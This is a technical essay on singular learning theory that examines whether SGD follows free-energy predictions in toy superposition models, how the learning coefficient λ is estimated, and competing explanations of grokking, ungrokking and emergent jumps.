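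A stricter test is whether SGD makes the *jumps* that free energy favours. All the runs used 1,000 examples, so we can compare that number with the critical sample size for each jump. The table uses the paper's convention without the ½. The figure for 4+ → 5 comes from Chen and colleagues, and the figure for 4++− → 4+ depends on estimated values of λ.

| Jump | Change in loss | Critical sample size | Favoured at 1,000 examples? | Seen under SGD? |
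|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4++− → 4+ | −0.049 | about 190 | Yes | Yes |
| 4+ → 5 | −0.035 | about 380 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 → 5+ | −0.007 | about 1,590 | No | Yes |
| 5 → 6 | −0.021 | 601 | Yes | No |

In the last two rows, SGD does the opposite of what free energy predicts. The jump from 5 to 5+ lowers the loss by too little to offset the extra complexity at 1,000 examples. This matches the posterior samples at that size, where the hexagon ranks first, the pentagon second and 5+ third. Some SGD runs still jumped from 5 to 5+, but none jumped to the hexagon, which the formula favours by more than 1,000 to 1.

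### Why the hexagon is hard to reach

Chen and colleagues suggest that the jump to the hexagon may just be very unlikely at any one step. The model's equations seem to give a more specific reason. In the pentagon, the output for the ignored feature is off for every possible input, and the feature's arrow is too short to switch on any other output. A small change to that arrow or its bias therefore doesn't change any output, so the gradient for those three weights is exactly zero on every example. It is also zero for every batch, however noisy the batches are.

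So the three weights stay where they are unless movement in the other arrows makes the dead output active again. The runs that went on to 5+ presumably arrived with the sixth output still active for some inputs. A posterior sampler can still move these weights when the output is dead, because it adds noise to every weight directly.

These are the same three directions that lower the pentagon's λ from 8.5 to 7. The free energy includes their volume, which is why the pentagon has a lower free energy than the hexagon on small data sets, but SGD can't explore them.

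An informal follow-up by Neubauer and Assis supports this explanation. They trained 4,000 of these autoencoders at ten levels of sparsity, half starting from noisy squares and half from a hexagon. Runs that started from squares often ended with at least one dead unit, which seemed to be the main reason for their higher losses. In the sparsest settings, where the hexagon is the best solution, those runs seldom found it. A few extra trials suggested that they would find it more often with a learning rate of 0.05, ten times the original rate.

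Their inputs were either on or off, so their best hexagon has longer arrows than that of Chen and colleagues, and the two sets of losses aren't comparable. With the longer arrows, the hexagon reproduces on–off inputs perfectly, but its loss on inputs of varying size would be 0.083, which is higher than the pentagon's.

Neubauer and Assis also used all the training data at every step, so there was no batch noise. The runs still clustered at distinct levels of loss, and solutions with lower loss tended to have higher estimated λ. The pattern therefore does not require SGD to behave like a random sampler.

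### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues give the jump from pentagon to hexagon as an example of a Bayesian transition with no counterpart in training. They hypothesise the converse, that whenever training jumps from one phase to another, there is some sample size at which the second phase becomes more probable than the first under the posterior. They call this switch the Bayesian antecedent of the jump.

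The word "some" makes the hypothesis much weaker than the claim that SGD follows free energy. The jump from 5 to 5+ counts in favour of the hypothesis because it has an antecedent at about 1,590 examples, even though the runs that made the jump had only 1,000 examples and moved to a phase with higher free energy.

Since training lowers the loss, a jump can have an antecedent only if λ rises, ignoring the constants. Every observed jump met this condition. The hypothesis also implies that if successive jumps occur in the same order in training as in the posterior, each should reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The first three rows of the table fit this, with critical sizes of about 190, 380 and 1,590.

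Almost any jump to a phase with lower loss would have passed this test. The 18 phases form 153 pairs, and by the published losses and estimates, the phase with the lower loss also has the lower estimated λ in only two of them. In both, the difference in λ is well within the error. Linear networks show the same staircase, which can be explained without the posterior, as the previous section described.

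Chen and colleagues call two of the jumps inconclusive. Both go from a square with three dead corners to one with two. Putting the estimates for these jumps into the formula gives critical sample sizes of roughly 14 and 23, far too small for a large-sample formula. In one case the estimated λ rises by 0.07, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 on each value. The result here depends on the formula's constants, which are considered unreliable.

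A much better test of the hypothesis would be a system where some downhill jumps lower λ and others raise it. If SGD avoided the jumps that lower λ, that would be hard to explain without free energy.

### How λ is estimated, and when the estimate fails

All of this depends on an estimate of λ, written λ̂. The method starts from the trained weights w* and wanders around them at random, recording how much the loss rises. Each step combines a small move downhill, some added noise, and a pull back towards w*. The technical name is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The strength of the noise is set so that, in the long run, a setting with excess loss ε turns up in proportion to

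$$e^{-n\varepsilon/\log n}.$$

By the volume law, the amount of weight space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), at least when the multiplicity is 1. Averaging ε over both factors gives λ log n / n. The estimate simply turns this around:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\big(\text{average loss while wandering} - \text{loss at } w^*\big).$$

For the loss w², the average excess is (log n)/(2n), so λ̂ is 1/2, as it should be.

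The excess loss has to be large enough to measure but small enough for the sampler to stay inside the phase, and in the toy model this range is narrow. With 1,000 examples and a λ of 7, the average excess would be about 0.048, which is larger than the gap of 0.035 between the pentagon and 4+. A sampler that reached its long-run distribution would spend much of its time in other phases. Only the pull towards w* and the shortness of the run keep the sampler in the phase where it started.

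The sampler sometimes escapes into a phase with lower loss. Its average loss then falls below the loss at w*, and λ̂ is negative. This happened in Chen and colleagues' training runs at the most degenerate squares. λ itself can't be negative, because a volume can't grow as the tolerance shrinks.

Tuning the estimator separately for each group of phases gave better values. This tuning used 5,000 examples and 10,000 steps, varied the step size by a factor of 100, and excluded any chain that spent more than 5% of its time below the starting loss. The estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon (true value 7), 9.9 for 5+ (true value 8.5) and 9.0 for the hexagon (true value 8.5). These are reasonably close, but the tuning required knowing the phases beforehand, which isn't possible during an ordinary training run. The values in the training plots therefore came from one fixed set of settings.

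The toy model is small enough that estimates of λ can be checked, but larger networks usually have no known true value to compare with. Deep linear networks are the exception, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi worked out their λ exactly. Murfet told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he had been very pessimistic about estimating λ at scale, and was surprised when the method gave fairly accurate values for linear networks with up to 100 million weights. He guesses that λ depends on a few robust features of the posterior, which even a crude sampler can detect.

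He also warned that linear networks are less degenerate than real ones, and that there is "basically no idea" whether the λ̂ values for language models are right. He trusts changes in λ̂ during training more than its absolute size. Neubauer and Assis recommend the same for their own estimates, which depended heavily on the settings.

Lakkapragada found a more troubling error in a much simpler model. A polynomial of degree d is a regular model with d + 1 coefficients, so λ should be about d/2. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points and got estimates below this value, with narrower input ranges giving lower estimates.

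Some coefficients have almost no effect on the loss. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the term x^500 is never larger than about 10^−150, so the sampler can change its coefficient over a huge range without noticeably changing the loss. Above degree 499 there are also more coefficients than data points, so some combinations of them have no effect on the training loss. The paper's explanation is that different polynomials can compute the same function when the inputs are restricted to an interval. That can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

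The estimator measures how many directions matter at a given noise level and on a given data set. This number differs from the λ in the theorems, but it may be more useful for predicting how a real network behaves on a finite data set.

### Do larger drops in free energy take longer?

If a network stays in a metastable phase until it escapes, free energy might also help to predict how long it stays there. Lakkapragada tested one version of this idea in December 2025. The hypothesis is that the time to grok grows exponentially with the difference in free energy between the memorising network and the generalising one. Ersoy and Wiesner's escape law is similar, but uses the height of a barrier instead of this difference.

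Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs, and estimated λ before and after each transition. Only 168 of the networks grokked. For these 168, a line fitted to the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy had a negative slope but fitted the data poorly.

Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as support, but the printed formula implies a positive one. A negative slope matches the verbal explanation only if the change is the final free energy minus the initial one, the reverse of the printed definition. The plot also has a selection problem, because it omits the 332 networks that hadn't grokked when training stopped. If large changes did cause long delays, the networks with the longest delays would be among those omitted.

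The second test used 60 toy models of superposition. This time the slope was positive, but it turned negative with a simpler jump-detection method that didn't smooth the loss curve first. Lakkapragada was right to call the result inconclusive, because the slope's sign depends on how a jump is defined.

The hypothesis has a more basic fault, which better data wouldn't fix. The rate of escape from a valley depends on the height of the barrier, not on the depth of the valley beyond it. Suppose a network is in valley A, and the ridge around it is 5 units high, measured in units of the noise. The typical waiting time is then proportional to e⁵, or about 150, whether valley B is 2 units lower than A or 20. B's depth affects only the time to return to A, which is proportional to e⁷ if B is 2 units lower and e²⁵ if it is 20 units lower.

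The two end states therefore determine the ratio of the forward and backward rates, but not either rate alone. Free energy and delay could still be correlated if regions of lower free energy happened to have higher or lower barriers around them, and the sign of the correlation could differ between tasks. Lakkapragada lists a way of estimating the barrier between two regions as future work, and until one exists, the relation between free energy and delay remains untested.

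### Is SGD a sampler?

The Bayesian view would need no antecedent hypothesis if SGD simply drew samples from the posterior. The best-known argument for this comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Near a minimum with curvature h, batch noise keeps SGD from settling completely. With learning rate η, batch size B and a variance s² in the gradients of single examples, the weight ends up scattered around the minimum with variance

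$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2Bh}, \quad\text{compared with}\quad \frac{1}{nh}\ \text{for the posterior.}$$

SGD's stationary distribution and the posterior are both Gaussian, and setting the learning rate to η = 2B/(ns²) makes them equal. So SGD with this constant learning rate samples from the posterior, as long as the loss is quadratic, the gradient noise is the same everywhere and the network stays near one minimum.

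Those conditions exclude nearly everything of interest here. Phases differ in λ because their losses are not quadratic in every direction, and a jump between phases leaves the valley by definition. Even within a valley, SGD can match the posterior's spread in one direction without matching it in the others, because the posterior spreads furthest in the flattest directions while SGD spreads only where there is gradient noise. The dead directions of the pentagon have no gradient noise, so SGD doesn't spread along them.

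The noise in these experiments was also far too weak to match the posterior for the 1,000 examples the networks trained on. At the pentagon, a rough calculation from the errors on individual examples gives s² of about 0.01 per weight. With Chen and colleagues' settings, SGD's scatter then matches the posterior for n = 2B/(ηs²), or about 800,000 examples. At n = 800,000, complexity counts for almost nothing compared with fit.

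This would account for both odd rows of the table. A posterior based on 800,000 examples gives 5+ more probability than the pentagon, so the jump to 5+ makes sense. It gives the hexagon even more, but Chen and colleagues' sampler was already getting stuck at 4,000 examples, so SGD is unlikely to cross a barrier when its noise is that weak.

A looser version of the claim has better evidence. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared how often training from random starting weights arrived at a particular function with an estimate of that function's posterior probability, and found a strong correlation. But the starting weights are drawn from something like the prior, so functions that occupy a lot of weight space have an advantage before training begins. The result also describes where many separate runs end up, and doesn't show that a single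 run moves between phases as the posterior would.

In the interview, Murfet says that applying predictions about Bayesian learning to SGD is not rigorously justified. He treats it as a guess to check by experiment.

### An experiment that would decide

The toy model could settle, for at least one network, whether gradient descent makes the jumps that free energy predicts. A useful test is one where free energy and loss rank the solutions differently. With 450 examples, the published constants imply odds of about 14 to 1 for the pentagon over the hexagon, although the hexagon has the lower loss. With 1,000 examples, they imply that the hexagon is more likely.

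To test this, somebody should train networks with each amount of data, starting half at the pentagon and half at the hexagon. If training follows free energy, most of the networks with 450 examples should end at the pentagon, including those that have to climb to a higher loss to get there. On the dynamical view, no network should make that climb, and each should stay where it started unless a path of decreasing loss leads away. Counting the crossings in both directions would also give the difference in free energy without any estimate of λ or the constants.

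For its noise to match the posterior at 1,000 examples, SGD would need batches of a single example and a learning rate of about 0.2, which is 40 times the one Chen and colleagues used and may make training unstable. It would be easier to add artificial noise of the right strength to every weight and compare these runs with ordinary SGD. If the networks with added noise switched phase at the predicted sample size and the SGD networks did not, free energy would correctly describe the posterior but not SGD training. If batch noise of the same average strength produced the same switches, this would be the first direct evidence for the Bayesian view that SGD follows free energy when the loss rises as well as when it falls.

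## Grokking: why a network leaves a memorising solution for a generalising one

In the toy model of superposition, the loss falls and the complexity rises at every jump. In grokking, complexity appears to fall instead. The network already fits its training data almost perfectly by the time its accuracy on unseen equations jumps, so a better fit can't explain the improvement. The usual Bayesian explanation is that the network moves to a simpler solution that fits the training data about equally well.

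### Why free energy alone can't explain the delay

Suppose the memorising solution has a λ of 50 and the generalising one a λ of 30, and that both fit the data perfectly and have equal constants. Their free energies differ by 20 log n, which favours the generalising solution by odds of 10²⁰ to 1 at 10 examples and 10⁶⁰ to 1 at 1,000. The complexity term favours the generalising solution from the second example onwards, so there is no critical sample size.

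The network reaches the memorising solution first and may stay there for 100,000 steps. Neither free energy nor the equilibrium theory of Rubin and colleagues can explain this delay in generalising.

Another difficulty is that L is the expected loss on new data. A memorising network does badly on new data, so the term nL would rule it out immediately. To compare the two solutions, researchers have to use the loss on the fixed training set instead. But each additional equation gives the network another answer to store, so the memorising solution changes with the training set. Its complexity can therefore depend on n, whereas Watanabe's theory treats λ as a constant. If the memorising solution becomes more complex as n grows, there can be a critical sample size even when both solutions fit the training set perfectly.

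### λ in a quadratic network

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) calculates λ for a network that learns addition modulo a prime p. The input has d = 2p entries, all zero except for two 1s that mark the numbers to add. Each of the K hidden units squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Each of the p outputs, one per possible answer, is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

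A hidden unit has d weights coming in and p going out. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the network's function unchanged, so only d + p − 1 directions per unit matter. There is also a cap on the total, because the outputs are p quadratic functions of the inputs, and each has d(d+1)/2 coefficients. λ is half the number of directions that matter:

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\min\Big\{K(d+p-1),\; p\,\tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}\Big\}.$$

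This holds at a typical solution, where no unit is redundant. Below the cap, it gives λ = K(3p−1)/2, which is Cullen and colleagues' value for the generalising solution.

For the memorising solution, they assume that training is still lazy, meaning the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the pK output weights adapt. λ is then at most pK/2. The table compares these values for a tiny network and for the size used in the paper's main experiment.

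| Value of λ | p = 5, K = 10 | p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising solution, at most | 25 | 27,136 |
| Generalising solution, all units in use | 70 | 80,896 |
| Cap in the general formula | 137.5 | 150,282 |
| Half the number of outputs in the whole task | 62.5 | 74,439 |

Taken at face value, these formulas imply that λ nearly triples when the network generalises, but the paper's explanation of grokking requires λ to fall.

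λ can fall only if the generalising solution uses a small part of the network. Cullen and colleagues allow for this. If only some of the hidden units do distinct work, their number replaces K in the formula, and λ falls when it is below about K/3. In the tiny network, that means three units or fewer. But three units can't fit addition modulo 5 exactly, because the five outputs vary in four independent ways even after subtracting their averages. In the larger network the limit is 343 units, which leaves much more room.

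However, Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to K. They take this as a sign that a wide network is not just a small solution with spare units added. If the trained network uses all its units, the formulas predict a rise in complexity at the transition. The two findings are compatible only if the network uses a roughly constant share of its units, less than a third.

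The comparison is also uneven because the hidden weights are fixed in the memorising formula but can change in the generalising one. Letting them change in both would raise the memorising value and might reverse which value is larger.

The formula also overestimates λ in the last row of the table. Addition modulo 5 has 25 possible sums, and the network gives 5 outputs for each, making 125 numbers. At a smooth solution of the kind the formula assumes, λ can't be more than half of this, or 62.5, but the formula gives 70. This is because it counts every change to the network's function on any input. Modular addition supplies only p² inputs, and changes that affect only other inputs don't affect the loss. The formula's value for the main experiment is too high for the same reason.

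Cullen and colleagues tested the formula by checking that the final estimates rise linearly with both p and K. They do, but pK/2 also rises linearly with both, so the test can't distinguish the generalising formula from the memorising one.

### What the estimates of λ did during training

The estimates made during training are better evidence that complexity falls. In their main experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the possible sums modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 random starts. Training accuracy levelled off early. The estimated λ then rose to a peak and declined while accuracy on unseen sums climbed, even though the estimate used only the training data. They found a similar pattern with other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

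*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) describes the hackathon project that produced the first estimates of λ for modular addition. Lakkapragada credits Panickssery and Vaintrob with showing that λ grows linearly with p in networks that generalise. A comment on their write-up questions whether the curve of estimated λ shows when generalisation starts. The curve does begin to rise more steeply around then, but the falling training loss could also explain this.

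The objection is reasonable, because if training hasn't reached the bottom of a valley, the sampler reaches some weights with a lower loss, which reduces the estimate. An early rise in the estimate may therefore only mean that the network has finished fitting its data.

The later decline is harder to dismiss, but the estimator's settings complicate it. Cullen and colleagues multiplied the loss by 30 in the sampler and added a pull of strength 5 towards the trained weights. In a direction where the loss rises as ½hw², the long-run contribution to the estimate is

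$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{30h}{30h+5}.$$

A direction with curvature h = 1 adds 0.43 to the estimate, and one with h = 0.01 adds 0.028, although each should add 0.5 to the true λ. The estimate can therefore fall because the loss valley flattens, even if the number of directions that contribute to λ stays the same. This may be why the estimate closely followed the total curvature of the loss throughout the transition.

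After the network had generalised, the curvature rose again, while the estimated λ continued to fall until it reached a plateau. Both changes would occur if a few directions became much steeper and many others flattened. This difference is the best sign in the paper that the solution became simpler as measured by λ, although most of it emerged after accuracy had stopped improving.

Changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate of λ for the same network by orders of magnitude, so Cullen and colleagues compare only estimates made with identical settings. They also treat the timing of the transition as dependent on the optimiser. Higher learning rates gave a smaller average gap between training and validation accuracy and a lower peak in λ. They describe this result as consistent with singular learning theory, although the theory doesn't predict it.

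### The cost of memorising in weight norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measure simplicity by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Their networks give each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. The loss falls as the probability of the correct answer rises. A network that already gets every training example right can therefore still reduce the loss by increasing the correct logits, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

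A circuit here means a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. It is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When a network contains both a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one, training can lower the penalised loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

The memorising and generalising solutions may have almost the same training loss, but their losses still differ once weight decay is included. If weight decay is treated as a Bayesian prior, this difference is part of the constant that the short free energy formula leaves out.

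The generalising circuit must develop more slowly than the memorising one, as well as being more efficient, or it would dominate from the start and there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which two lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted the strength of each.

- With an efficient but slow generalising table, the test loss fell late, as in grokking.
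- With a less efficient generalising table, the test loss never fell.
- With two tables that grew at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately.

The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but it doesn't explain why a real generalising circuit is learned slowly. Varma and colleagues leave that question open.

The generalising circuit becomes the more efficient one as the dataset grows, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights for each additional example, whereas a generalising circuit already gives the right answer. Suppose that reaching a certain logit by memorising takes 0.02 units of squared norm per example, while the generalising circuit takes 30 units in total. Memorising then needs less norm only when there are fewer than 1,500 examples. Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size, which is a critical sample size in which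 weight norm replaces λ.

To test the argument, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. Some networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise. Others trained on large sets of correct sums, and the researchers checked that over 95% of the size of these networks' logits came from the wave-based calculation they use to generalise. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot between random starts, so the critical dataset size also differs between runs.

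### Reversing grokking by removing data

If weight norm determines which circuit a network uses, a network that has generalised should return to memorising when enough of its training data is removed. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the sums and then continuing on a small subset, all of which the networks already answered correctly.

When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Accuracy changed sharply with subset size, and they found the same behaviour on several other tasks.

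Slow feature learning can't explain this result, because these networks had already learned the features they needed. The amount of data must affect which solution training favours, as well as how quickly training finds it. This agrees with the theory of Lyu and colleagues, in which late training with weight decay moves towards smaller weights whether or not the resulting solution generalises.

The critical dataset size hardly moved when Varma and colleagues changed the strength of weight decay. Their theory predicts this, since weight decay scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. The result is also some evidence against the idea that volume determines which circuit the network settles on. Free energy includes a volume term that doesn't grow with weight decay, so a stronger penalty should generally shift the balance between volume and norm. However, this argument assumes that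 training resembles posterior sampling closely enough for volume to matter.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might use both. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, with ten random starts at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six networks generalised only partially, which the researchers call semi-grokking, and one of these ended with a test accuracy of 83%.

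Their theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. In a network that multiplies κ weights along each path, the logit grows as the κth power of the size of the weights. The squared norm needed for a given logit is therefore proportional to

$$(\text{logit})^{2/\kappa}.$$

If κ is 4, the weight-decay penalty grows as the square root of the logit. One circuit with a logit of 4 has a penalty of 2, while two equally efficient circuits with logits of 2 each have a combined penalty of 2.83, so the network should settle on one circuit. Splitting the logit between two circuits lowers the penalty only if κ is below 2, but a one-layer transformer multiplies more than two weights along its main paths, so its κ should be above 2.

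The six runs that generalised only partly are weaker support for the theory than the reversal is. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the six would have done the same with more training. They suggest that the network moves through several generalising circuits, each more efficient and slower to develop than the last.

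The theory's main limitation is that it relies on weight decay, which grokking doesn't require. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits to some extent, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but their experiments don't test the idea.

### When the learning rate decides

Even if one solution is preferable, training may not reach it. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) examines this in a two-layer network. After a lazy phase, training changes each hidden unit in a way that increases a quantity measuring how strongly the unit's output is related to the correct answers. Tian calls this quantity energy, but because training raises it, high energy here doesn't correspond to high free energy.

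With all the data and squared hidden units, the only peaks of this energy for addition modulo an odd number M are waves of a single frequency. These are useful features because they also work on unseen sums. When the network sees only part of the data, the peaks change shape. Tian proved that the generalising ones are very likely to survive if the number of training sums is at least of order

$$M\log M.$$

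For M = 127, this is about 615 of the 16,129 possible sums, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. The required share of the data falls as M grows, and the boundary in Tian's experiments followed the predicted curve.

This boundary differs from the critical dataset size, at which the two solutions are equally efficient. Tian's theorem gives the conditions under which the generalising features are stable. These features can be metastable, meaning that they are stable even though the memorising features have higher energy.

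Between these extremes, both kinds of peak can exist, and the learning rate can determine which one training reaches. With M = 127 and 3,225 training sums (20% of the total), learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalising solutions, while 0.005 led to memorising solutions with much higher energy. Tian explains that small steps keep the hidden units near the generalising peak, while large steps can carry them to the higher, memorising peak.

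In this range, ranking the solutions by Tian's energy, or by λ and weight norm, can't predict the result unless the ranking takes the learning rate into account. This also shows that the optimiser can affect whether a network generalises, as well as how long it takes.

In Tian's analysis, weight decay also helps the hidden layer keep learning. Once the output layer has fitted the training data, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the weight decay, provided the decay is small. Without weight decay, the hidden units receive almost no gradient and may stop learning. With M = 71, networks trained on 40% of the sums generalised with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero. Weight decay can therefore speed up grokking by maintaining the gradient, even without any preference for small weights.

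### How long the network waits

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time to generalise depends on the training settings. The study covered 384 combinations of task, width, data, learning rate and weight decay, using networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. The best-fitting power law for these runs was

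$$T \propto (\text{width})^{-0.27}\,(\text{data})^{-2.04}\,(\text{learning rate})^{-0.50}\,(\text{weight decay})^{-0.64},$$

where T is the number of steps and "data" is the share of all possible equations in the training set. (Kataria writes λ for weight decay, which has nothing to do with the learning coefficient.) Doubling the data makes generalisation about 4.1 times faster. The corresponding factors are 1.6 for weight decay, 1.4 for the learning rate and 1.2 for width. The formula explains 73% of the variation in log T.

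The strong effect of data fits the idea that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, but it also fits most other explanations. The power law also can't hold close to the critical size. It implies that when the training set is around 25 to 30% of the data, removing one percentage point lengthens the wait for generalisation by only 7 or 8%, compared with 40 to 50% in Power and colleagues' permutation task. The smallest training sets for addition in Kataria's study had about 3,800 sums, well above the range in which Varma and colleagues found partial grokking.

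The other exponents offer a test of whether shrinking weights set the delay. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, multiplies each weight at every step by

$$1 - (\text{learning rate})\times(\text{weight decay}),$$

before adding the usual gradient step. If the network simply had to wait for its weights to shrink by a certain factor, T would be inversely proportional to both settings, and both exponents would be −1. The measured values are −0.50 and −0.64. However, the fit leaves out the 59 runs that didn't generalise in time. Such runs were more common at low weight decay, so the true dependence on weight decay may be steeper.

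Kataria also tracked the weights directly in 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay. In all 14, the weight norm fell steadily after the network had memorised its data, and the median norm at generalisation was 42% of its value at memorisation. The norm at memorisation didn't predict when a run would generalise, but how fast it fell did. We would expect this from the weight-norm explanation. But weight decay would shrink the weights during a long plateau anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the shrinking causes generalisation.

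The paper describes a sharp phase boundary at a weight decay of about 1. Nearly all runs at or above that value generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorising solutions are stable below the boundary, no matter how long training lasts.

The experiment can't establish that, because any run that needed more than 150,000 steps counted as a failure. Many runs below the boundary did generalise, and so did the original million-step run without weight decay. The boundary may therefore mark only where the typical waiting time exceeds the time limit.

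### λ, weight norm or description length

The λ explanation has a possible counterexample. In a side note, Lakkapragada compares two models of a sine-wave regression task. The memorising model was a wide ReLU network, and the generalising model was a linear regression with waves as its inputs. The memorising network had the lower estimated λ, which Lakkapragada attributes to the many ways a wide network can change its weights without changing its function.

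The note gives no numbers and compares two different architectures, so it doesn't contradict the decline in λ that Cullen and colleagues measured within a single network. But it challenges the assumption that a memorising solution must have a high λ. A solution can occupy a lot of weight space because the network has many redundant weights, which don't necessarily help it on new data.

Description length, the number of bits needed to write down a solution, would also produce a critical sample size. Storing one answer modulo 113 takes log₂113, or about 6.8 bits, so memorising the answers to 1,500 sums takes about 10,200 bits. A rule that generates the answers has a fixed length. Kataria asks whether an argument of this kind could predict the boundary in weight decay, but doesn't measure the description length of any trained network. λ gives only part of the description length, because it leaves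 out the constant.

For networks trained with weight decay, the evidence favours weight norm over λ as the explanation. Varma and colleagues used weight norm to predict that removing data would reverse grokking, then observed the reversal at a critical dataset size that didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The evidence for λ is mostly a correlation during training, from an estimator that also responds to the steepness of the loss. Estimating λ in the reversal experiment would be a stricter test. If λ determines which solution training favours, the memorising solution should have the lower λ below the critical size and the higher λ above it.

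Weight norm can't be the general explanation for grokking, because networks can grok without weight decay and even while their weight norm grows. In those cases, the change from fixed to learned features explains the delay before the network generalises. Neither λ nor description length has yet passed a comparable test.

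## Are the jumps true phase transitions or fast, smooth changes?

Most explanations of grokking treat the jump as a switch between two kinds of solution. Sceptics reply that a steep curve doesn't prove there was a switch. The network may have improved gradually while its score reflected little of the improvement, and even if the network did change quickly, the change need not be a phase transition in the sense used in physics.

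### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the best-known version of this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models get larger, and they attributed this to the way the abilities are scored. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If it earns credit only when every digit is right, its score is p¹⁰. The score rises only from 0.1% to 2.8% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then climbs to 60% as p reaches 0.95.

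Schaeffer and colleagues found that performance on addition problems improved gradually and predictably with model size when they gave credit for partly correct answers (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The same argument applies equally well to training time.

Scoring that gives partial credit doesn't remove every jump. The grid-filling network's squared error stayed flat and then dropped, even though squared error gives credit for near misses. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for two sets of exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the model's general training loss fell below a certain level, whether it was measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct answer.

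*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks that learned addition from different random starts. Their scores on longer sums fell into two clusters even with a continuous measure (the largest loss on any one symbol of the answer), so a threshold in the scoring can't explain the clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how many measures in a large collection of tests showed a sudden jump, and found few. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that their rule was strict. The gap between the best and worst scores had to be 100 times the median gap between neighbouring models. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the ratio would be only 8.5, so the jump from 20% to 90% wouldn't count.

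### Progress that the loss doesn't show

A network can also change steadily while its loss curve stays flat. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to find a few relevant inputs among many and multiply them together, as in the hardest target of Abbe and colleagues. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly. The gradient was slightly different for the relevant inputs from the start, and training gradually amplified that difference, so the networks weren't searching at random. A measure of how far the weights had moved showed progress throughout the plateau.

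Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did the same for grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and found that the finished network did the sums by representing the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. They then measured how well the network performed throughout training with only those waves, and with those waves removed. The wave-based calculation developed over thousands of passes through the data, while the ordinary test loss stayed high. The test loss fell sharply only later, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

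Both studies show that accuracy can jump even when the mechanism behind it changes gradually. In the linear network from the dynamical view, for example, a feature of strength 1 that starts at a millionth of its final size grows a thousandfold in the first 3.5 units of time, which is half the wait before the jump. During that time, the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.499.

However, hidden progress doesn't explain why the last part is fast. Nanda and colleagues could build their measures only after they knew the final solution. Abbe and colleagues found that progress during such a plateau is barely usable. The posterior can also jump even if the network changes gradually along its training path.

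### Grokking in models with nothing to discover

A more radical objection is that models too simple to switch mechanisms also grok. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear model trained by gradient descent to match a linear teacher. The loss of such a model has a single valley, so there is no second solution to switch to. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold, and still saw test accuracy rise long after training accuracy.

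A simplified version of their calculation explains both the delay and the sharp rise. Let h be the curvature of the training loss in its flattest direction. The error in the weights shrinks as e^(−ht) in that direction, and late in training the training loss is h times the generalisation error. When h is small, the training loss therefore passes any given threshold earlier, by

$$\frac{\ln(1/h)}{2h}.$$

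For random inputs, h is about (1 − √(d/N))², where d is the number of weights and N the number of examples. The delay is about 14 units of time with twice as many examples as weights, and about 1,130 with 11% more examples than weights.

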